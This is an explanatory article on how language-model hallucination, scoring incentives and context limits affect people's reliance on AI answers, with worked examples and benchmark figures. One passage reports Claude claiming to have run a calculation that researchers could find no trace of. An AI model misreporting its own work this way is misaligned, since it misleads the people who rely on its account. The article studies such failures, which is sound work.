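# How Fabricated Answers and Context Limits Affect People's Reliance on Language Models

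## What hallucination, context limits, trust and reliance mean

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on them, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. The models have two well-known weaknesses. They sometimes produce false statements that sound confident. They can also process only a limited amount of text at once, and they use that text less well as it gets longer. The harm from either weakness depends a good deal on whether the reader accepts the answer, checks it or rejects it.

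Sam Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, described asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. The summary credited the paper with proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%, which Illingworth knew was wrong because he had co-written it. Illingworth and Jack (2018), in *Rhyme and reason*, interpreted poems by members of two community groups to learn what the members knew and thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in their paper. The summary also got the year wrong.

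Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was his. The summary was well written, and he observed that a number like 27% is "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". One anecdote can't show how often such errors happen, and Illingworth finds that invented references have nearly vanished from his own use. But this one illustrates most of the terms that need defining.

### How a model comes to write a false sentence

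A model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The software splits the user's request into tokens, and the model calculates a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the answer is complete. Because the software picks partly at random, the same question can produce different answers.

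Predicting the next word can produce facts. *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a sentence that stops just before naming the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*. The most likely continuation is the right answer because the model has learned that pattern from its training text. In training, the model guesses the next word of a real passage, and an algorithm compares the guess with the actual word and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual word more probable. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the finished model keeps the adjusted parameters but no copies of the texts.

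None of these steps checks whether a sentence is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. After the words "boosts memory by" in a summary, a percentage is a plausible continuation whether or not the paper being summarised contains one. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know, but the statistics of training and the way developers grade models often favour a guess.

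Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a partial check against fabrication in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a competing signal, active for familiar names, switches that default off. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When researchers activated the familiarity signal artificially, the model said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has learned nothing else about the person. The check tests whether a name is familiar, not whether a sentence is true. That would fit an invented finding in a real paper by a real author, though nobody traced the computation in Illingworth's case.

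Web search helps by adding outside text to the model's input, but the model still writes its answer token by token. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to open the links and check for themselves.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is false content that a model states as if it were true, including invented sources, quotations and figures. The 27% figure is a clear example. Three other kinds of error look much the same to a reader but have different causes, and researchers disagree about some of the distinctions.

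*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, does not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it matches the model's training text. Its example is a hypothetical model whose training text ends in September 2023. When asked, after the 2024 Paris games, where the latest Summer Olympics were held, the model answers Tokyo. By contrast, a description of a Hong Kong bookshop that never existed does count as a hallucination. Newer information would correct the Olympics answer, but the model should abstain when asked about the bookshop.

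In a reasoning error, the model has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion from them, as when it gives two correct dates and subtracts them wrongly. Reasoning errors are not always easy to separate from fabrication. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude was asked for a cosine it couldn't easily work out, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they could find no trace of one inside the model. Although the final number is a reasoning failure, the reported calculation is closer to a fabrication.

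The terms are hardest to apply when a model misreads a supplied document. Bang and colleagues call any departure from a supplied text an "intrinsic" hallucination, even if the answer is true. If a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a user asks where the games took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination by their definition. For studying what readers do, it is more useful to separate added content from distorted content. A figure that the document does not contain is an invention, while a real finding stated too strongly is a misreading. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) gives invention its own test category.

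Illingworth now encounters the second kind more often than the first. He cites a comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them. In one part of the comparison, chatbots were nearly five times as likely as human summarisers to generalise too broadly, a result that Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* also reports. Asking the chatbots to avoid inaccuracies made them exaggerate more.

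His own case is hard to classify because he does not mention whether he gave Claude the text of the paper or only its title. The 27% is a hallucination either way, but a benchmark that tests recall from training would detect this kind of mistake only if he gave the title alone, and one that tests fidelity to a document would detect it only if he supplied the text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the general point that the definition shapes what a benchmark measures, which is a good reason to check what two published hallucination rates counted before comparing them.

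### Text that does not fit, and text that fits but goes unused

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists what counts towards this limit: the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, attached documents and images, the output of tools such as web search, and the answer itself, along with any reasoning the model writes before it. Several of Anthropic's models have windows of one million tokens (several hundred thousand English words), and others have windows of 200,000 tokens. What a model learned in training does not count towards the limit, because it is stored in the model's parameters.

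The most obvious problem with a context limit is that the text may not fit. A developer who sends too much gets an error message. A chat application may instead keep the conversation going by dropping the oldest messages or by using compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. A condition the user set in the first message may then be shortened or lost.

A model can also use text poorly when all of it fits in the context window. It may, for example, miss a clause in the middle of a long report. According to Anthropic's documentation, accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot or context degradation. A larger window therefore does not guarantee that the model will use every page equally well. This problem is harder for users to suspect than overflow, because no error message appears and the text is within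 the advertised limit.

Neither failure necessarily involves a hallucination. A model that has lost a user's instruction may write an answer that is entirely true but useless for the user's purpose. Hallucinations can also occur with short inputs. Illingworth and Jack's paper, for example, is ten journal pages long, a small fraction of even a 200,000-token window.

### Trust and reliance

Trusting a chatbot is different from relying on its answers, though everyday speech treats the two as nearly the same. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. To trust a machine or a person is to expect their help in reaching a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one is exposed to the consequences. Beliefs shape this attitude, which shapes an intention,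 but people act on the intention only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

Researchers usually measure trust in language models by asking people whether they expect the answers to be right, and reliance by watching whether people adopt them. The two can differ widely in the same person, as Illingworth shows. He reports that the tools have become much better, but he still asks for the original source of every number he means to repeat, and then opens it. This is verification, which means checking an answer against something other than the answer itself. Asking the model for a source is not enough, because the model can invent both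 the source and the quotation.

Lee and See were mainly interested in whether trust is deserved. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

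Lee and See want trust to do more than match a system's ability on average. It should also have resolution, so that a large difference in ability produces a large difference in trust, and specificity, so that trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time rather than to the system as a whole. Calibrated trust in a language model is therefore high where the model is usually right and low where it is usually wrong. Someone might reasonably trust a chatbot's outline of a famous theory but distrust the page number it gives for an obscure article.

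A survey answer about trusting AI is weak evidence of what the same person will do with a particular answer. Lee and See hold that people tend to rely on automation they trust, but their review includes a 1993 result that is the opposite of what one would expect. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for low scorers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites later work in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance either, and therefore looks at the trust people report after each decision.

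### One hundred answers

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. Researchers have to count both. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Anna accepts all of them, so she overrelies on the model 10 times and never underrelies on it. Ben rejects 30 answers, 8 of them wrong, so he overrelies twice and underrelies 22 times.

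| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 22 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 70% |
| Misjudged answers | 10 | 24 |

Anna accepts every wrong answer, while Ben accepts one in five of them. Ben also rejects 22 of the 90 right answers, about 24%, and Anna rejects none. If Ben had picked his 30 rejections at random, they would have included about 3 wrong answers. They included 8, so he has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Anna shows no such ability, but she misjudges fewer answers because the model is usually right.

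Whether Anna or Ben does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, Anna's total is 10*k* and Ben's is 2*k* + 22, so Ben does better once *k* exceeds 2.75. Anna's habit is probably fine for film trivia, but it is not fine for the dose of a medicine. Ben can also check the 30 answers he doubts before discarding them. Illingworth estimates two minutes per check, so in an hour he would find the 8 errors and recover the 22 right answers.

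The acceptance rate shows very little about whether a person accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. A person who accepts 90 may have rejected exactly the 10 wrong ones, or may have rejected 10 right ones and accepted all 10 wrong ones. Stated trust alone doesn't show this either. If Anna and Ben both say they expect about 90 answers in 100 to be right, both are correct about the model's average, but we still don't know which answers each would accept.

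Experiments do not always measure both kinds of mistake. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. If an experiment measured only overreliance, a person who rejected every AI answer would get a perfect score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes other studies that test whether a person does better with AI help than alone. This is a sensible test, but Anna could pass it without exercising any judgment.

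Acceptance can also overstate reliance, since Anna may have already known many of the answers. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments used a two-step design: people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then decided whether to change theirs. Cases where the person and the model initially disagree reveal the most about reliance.

This counting requires someone who knows which 10 answers are wrong. Experimenters know because they chose the questions, and some tell participants after each decision whether the answer was right, which is called ground-truth feedback. Outside the laboratory, people often get no such feedback, or get it late from a colleague or a judge, although Illingworth knew the correct answer before he asked.

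## Questions a model cannot answer: why it guesses

In May 2025 a group of researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely available Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

The anecdote opens a preprint that OpenAI released in September 2025. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace such guesses to two causes. Next-word prediction produces some false statements even when the training text contains none, and the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing over abstaining. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which matters because they put much of the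 blame on tests that the whole industry uses.

### From writing sentences to sorting them

The first half compares writing a valid sentence with judging whether a finished sentence is valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that writing is harder. If a model's probabilities would do badly at sorting valid statements from errors, the model must also produce errors when it writes. This is useful because researchers have studied sorting problems for decades and know which ones cannot be learned. In an example OpenAI uses, a program can learn to sort pet photographs into cats and dogs, but no program, however advanced, can learn to sort them by the pet's birthday, because the pictures contain no pattern that would reveal the date.

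The proof starts with a finite set of plausible texts and divides it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. It assumes the training text is free of errors. The trained model assigns each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

Next comes a sorting test. Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in real writing, and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities do the sorting. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and as an error otherwise. The sorting error rate is the share of test items that this rule gets wrong. The theorem is then:

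error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the group of texts it rates above the threshold and the share of real text in that group. A weather forecaster passes a similar test if the average forecast chance of rain matches the fraction of days on which it rains. Training on next-word prediction tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling the group's probabilities up or down.

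The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the sorting rule can fail. If the rule passes an error as valid, the model has given that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the error's weight in the test. If the rule rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model must give the low-rated group about the same total probability as the group has in real text, so the rest of that total goes to false statements.

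The bound can come close to the model's actual error rate, as a birthday example shows. Suppose the training text never mentions Maria's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the sorting error rate is ½. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem implies that the model names a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.725%. The actual figure is 364/365, or 99.726%.

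None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly and its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-behaved finished model ought to be poorly calibrated in this sense. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, limits its claim to calibrated models, though its title sounds more absolute.

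### Facts that appear once

We assumed that Maria's birthday was missing from the training text. To say anything about a real model, we need to know how much is missing, and nobody can count that directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the things that appear exactly once.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the text. By Turing's estimate, the next such statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday has not yet appeared. If a model is asked about people in the same proportions, about 20% of the questions will be about birthdays it never saw, and any date it gives for those will nearly always be wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is therefore that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model can be expected to hallucinate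 on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many facts the model never saw, not because the model forgets what it saw once.

The exact bound is slightly weaker because it subtracts three terms: about half a percentage point for birthdays (2 divided by the 364 wrong dates), a term that shrinks as the training text grows, and δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate no higher than roughly the share of once-seen facts, so the estimate is close to exact in this setting. The 2026 version accounts for both questions and training examples in which the right response is "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala had left out both. Including such examples does not remove the problem.

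Models rarely get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats both many times. They are more likely to be wrong about the date of death of someone who appears only in a local obituary.

The once-seen rule fits invented references less well. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other authors cite them, so few titles should appear only once. Yet models became notorious for making up references, including case law that some lawyers have filed in court. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. Letter-counting errors have a similar explanation, which is that models read tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 every time. Both explanations are plausible, but they come after the fact, while the once-seen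 rule gives a numerical prediction, though only for facts with no pattern.

### How scoring rewards a guess

The training that follows next-word prediction removes many hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues think that more remain than necessary because of how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and an abstention has none, so guessing is the better policy however unsure the model is.

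Exam boards solved this problem long ago by taking points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and an abstention scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* then scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. If only accuracy counts, the same model would average 0.6 points and should guess.

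| Confidence required | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy only) | 0 | +0.6 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so they propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

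Such penalties are rare. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench, which grades answers to real users' questions, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. On its ten-point scale, an answer that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, while a helpful answer that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and two of its own small models. The first three rows below are its published results, and the rest are calculated from them.

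| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 33% | 99% |
| Points per 100 questions if an error costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

A leaderboard that ranked the two models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, o4-mini falls far behind, and even the more cautious model would have scored higher by never answering.

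GPT-5-mini seems to have known about as much as o4-mini. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison and told both models that wrong answers would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its errors also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%. The extra answers included about 6 right ones and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so most of the earlier abstentions had been well judged.

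In February 2026, researchers tried a simple remedy on four larger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked at accuracy alone would have rejected the remedy. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the remedy raised every model's score at every penalty. This included a penalty of zero, where the models used the comparison to choose the better of their two answers.

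Stating the penalty did not eliminate the models' overconfidence, though. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they were still guessing when they should have abstained. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy, but it does not show how much of today's hallucination those scores cause. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

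### Current models, and why their rates look so different

Some newer tests count abstentions separately from wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test consists of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions neither raise nor lower it. At launch, leading models scored only slightly above zero.

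Models now do much better. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two means it gets about 12% of the questions wrong, and it answers the remaining 9% partly or not at all. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the difference in scores.

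The same leaderboard publishes a "hallucination rate", which ranks the models quite differently. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon come first with 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third with 8%. Fable 5.2's rate works out to about 57% on the same definition.

That 57% is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, not among all its answers. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 did not get about 21 fully right, and it gave wrong answers to about 12 of those. A model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%, which is how a tiny model can rank near the top. OpenAI similarly points out that a model with no knowledge of the Māori language can easily say so, while a model with a little knowledge has to work out how far it goes.

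The net score is biased too. It takes off one point per error, however harmful the error is, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model's net score can therefore improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by 7 points on AA-Omniscience while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, because it answered more often when unsure. For example, a hypothetical model with 50 right answers, 18 wrong answers and 32 abstentions has a net score of 32 and a hallucination rate of 36%. If its successor has 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions, the net score rises to 40 and the rate to 50%. The successor gives ten more right answers and two more wrong ones, so whether it is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

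Google's models now abstain much more often. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version of the test, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The questions have changed since, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists lower hallucination as one of the two main reasons for that model's overall gains. Developers can evidently train a model to abstain without making it useless, and this one also did better on a prominent ranking.

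A published error rate depends heavily on its denominator. GPT-5-thinking-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA amount to 26% of all questions, 54% of the questions it answered, or 33% of those it didn't answer correctly. The rate also depends on the choice of questions. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA deliberately use hard ones, so their error rates don't show how often a chatbot is wrong about the things people ordinarily ask.

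### Chatbots and the 2026 midterms

The US elections of November 2026 prompted several tests with more ordinary questions. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest and took the wording of its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven chatbots and AI search products.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics in an October sample contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A smaller share of answers, 5.9%, could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

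The 13.9% also counts outdated answers, so it is not a hallucination rate. Other election tests used different criteria and got different numbers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found fault with 29% of the responses to its general English-language questions, but its count includes incomplete answers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In the same study, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure is much more alarming than Gardner's finding that 5.1% of answers across all questions contained a clear factual error, but both can be correct because they count different problems.

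### What web search changes

Search is most useful for the facts that next-word prediction handles worst. A model with search can look up an obituary instead of having to memorise it. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and got "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer would have been the Production Guild of Great Britain, the kind of name a search engine finds easily.

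But some answers, such as many people's birthdays, are not on the web, so a model that searches for them must still choose between guessing and abstaining. The theorem also covers models with search, because it concerns the probabilities a system gives to its possible outputs and makes no assumption about how the system arrives at them.

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search products excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each product to identify the article and its source. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the products were generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, ChatGPT Search was the only product to answer all 200 queries, and it was completely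 right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. The test dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current products, but it shows that web access does not ensure that a product will abstain when it cannot answer accurately.

Search also brings in other people's mistakes. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, October 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. When a model repeats an error from such a page, a reader who follows the link will find the same error there.

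Better sources are one remedy. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT was now drawing on voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials and tracks changes. Schaul and Duncan mention OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships of this kind and conclude that they did not prevent significant errors. This is not surprising, because a vetted list of deadlines helps with deadlines, but the *Post*'s guides also had to get every race and candidate right.

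### Would people use a model that abstains more?

Abstaining often may be bad for business, because people who open a chatbot for an answer may switch to one that guesses. In the rerun of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini left 63% of the questions unanswered and o4-mini less than 3%. o4-mini would look more helpful to someone without the answer key. Users notice an abstention at once, but they may discover a wrong answer weeks later or never. A company that tracks how many customers come back would therefore notice customers lost to abstentions long before it noticed any lost to wrong answers.

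The objection is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for or against it. Kalai and colleagues tested models, not users. They concede the equivalent point about developers, who are slow to adopt methods that reduce hallucination because those methods often also reduce accuracy.

Users would lose less than they might think if models abstained more often. When GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining, fewer than one in ten of its extra answers were right, so users would do better to look up those questions elsewhere. SimpleQA's questions are meant to be hard, so the benchmark exaggerates how often a model would need to abstain in daily use. That need also shrinks as models learn more. Fable 5.2 leaves only about 9% of the questions on AA-Omniscience without a full answer and still ranks first. It has room to abstain on some of the 12% that it gets wrong.

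A model can also leave out the doubtful detail, ask what the user means, or offer a guess and label it as one. These options keep more of the useful content than a refusal does, but a labelled guess works only if readers pay attention to the label. Kalai and colleagues suggest withholding low-confidence answers from people who ignore such warnings. Matching caution to the stakes is harder. Open rubrics do this in a test, but the same researchers acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want the model to be. The model therefore has to infer the stakes from the question, which could be about a pub quiz or a prescription.

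When a model declines to answer, the user still lacks the information, even if declining is better than guessing. In the midterm test, 32% of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Gardner's figures do not show whether people who ask such questions in Spanish would then find an election office's website, try another chatbot or give up.

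## Long documents: what a model misses in text it was given

A model that guesses someone's birthday usually does so because it never learned the date, but a model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is in a document it was given. If a tenant uploads a 60-page lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give, the model may miss the relevant clause or answer from the wrong one. This can happen even though 60 pages come to perhaps 40,000 tokens, a small part of the largest context windows.

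Researchers agree that models often use long inputs less well than short ones, but they disagree about why. Some blame length itself, while others blame passages that resemble the one the model needs, since a longer document usually contains more of them. Both explanations start from attention, the operation that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token.

### How attention divides its weight

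For each new token, attention gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is at that point. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the formula for the weight on the relevant text, which amounts to:

weight = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^t over all the other tokens)

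Here *s* is the score of the relevant text, *t* is the score of each other token, and *e* is about 2.718. A token that scores one point higher than another therefore gets about 2.7 times as much weight. Because the weights always add up to the same total, the relevant text can lose weight even if its score stays the same.

Suppose the notice clause in the lease has a score of 8 and every other token is filler with a score of −4. Then e^8 is about 2,981 and e^−4 is about 0.018. With 1,000 filler tokens, the filler totals about 18, and the clause gets 2,981/2,999 of the weight, or 99%. With 100,000, the filler totals about 1,832, and the clause gets 62%.

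If the short lease also contains ten near-matches that each score 7, such as the notice periods for repairs, inspections and rent increases, they add about 10,966 to the total, and the clause's share falls to 21%.

| Filler tokens (score −4) | Near-matches (score 7) | Weight on the clause (score 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 73% |
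| 1,000 | 10 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 19% |

One near-match takes as much weight as about 60,000 filler tokens. Once all ten are present, another 99,000 filler tokens make little difference.

This example is simplified, and its scores are invented. A real clause spans many tokens, and a real model runs attention many times for each new token, with different scores each time. The effect of length also depends heavily on the gap between the scores. If the filler scored −8, the clause would keep about 99% of the weight even among 100,000 filler tokens. A model that learns to score irrelevant text low enough can therefore handle a lot of it.

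A model can give less attention to the relevant text and still answer correctly. Liu measured attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, and found that performance hardly suffered until the attention weight on the relevant text fell to about 35%, then got worse quickly below that.

### Evidence in the middle

The best-known early finding comes from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson F. Liu and colleagues. It reported that models did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the input and better when it was near either end, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped.

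Recent models show the same pattern as the now-obsolete models of 2023. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a test that compared models' accuracy by where the one sentence that answered a question appeared in inputs of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, two recent Chinese models, were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle. So was Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs instead of writing freely. On another set of documents, Jev was 93.5% accurate on those of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% accurate on those of around 20,000.

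Models also do worse on long inputs when the evidence is well placed, so position can't be the whole explanation. In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and reported in *Context Rot* that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. But longer inputs usually also contain more distracting material, so a result like this doesn't show whether the length or the distracting material caused the decline.

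### Is it the length or the competition?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length by making the relevant text as easy to find as possible. They split standard test problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge into evidence and a question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two. The evidence always came first, where models find text most easily. In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and the question exactly.

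Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, recited general-knowledge problems as well at 30,000 tokens as it did on short inputs, getting 970 of 1,000 perfectly right. But its accuracy in answering those problems fell by 24.2%. On a simpler task, the model read the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. Its accuracy started at 96% and fell by well over half within 7,000 tokens, although its ability to recite the values fell by only 8%.

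Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, since the text might have distracted the models, but performance still fell. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 equals x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that the value of x2 was unknown and unhelpfully abstained from answering.

Finally, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. The position numbers assigned to the tokens still put a long gap between the two. With 30,000 masked tokens, scores for Llama and a similar-sized model from Mistral fell by 7.9 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task.

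Liu instead held the length fixed and changed the filler. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was more statements about secret codes. Most gave codes for other things, but some gave a different code for the river.

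With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B got at least 96% of the codes right at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. With competing filler, it got only 11% to 21% right at 8,000 tokens and above. At 32,000 tokens, neutral numbers typically lowered the model's probability for the right code by less than 1%, while competing statements divided it by more than 100. Across five models, how much attention remained on the evidence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in this loss, while length accounted for 2% to 8%.

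| | Du and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to do | Solve a problem | Repeat a code |
| What filled the space | Essays, blank spaces, masked tokens | Neutral text, competing statements, masked tokens |
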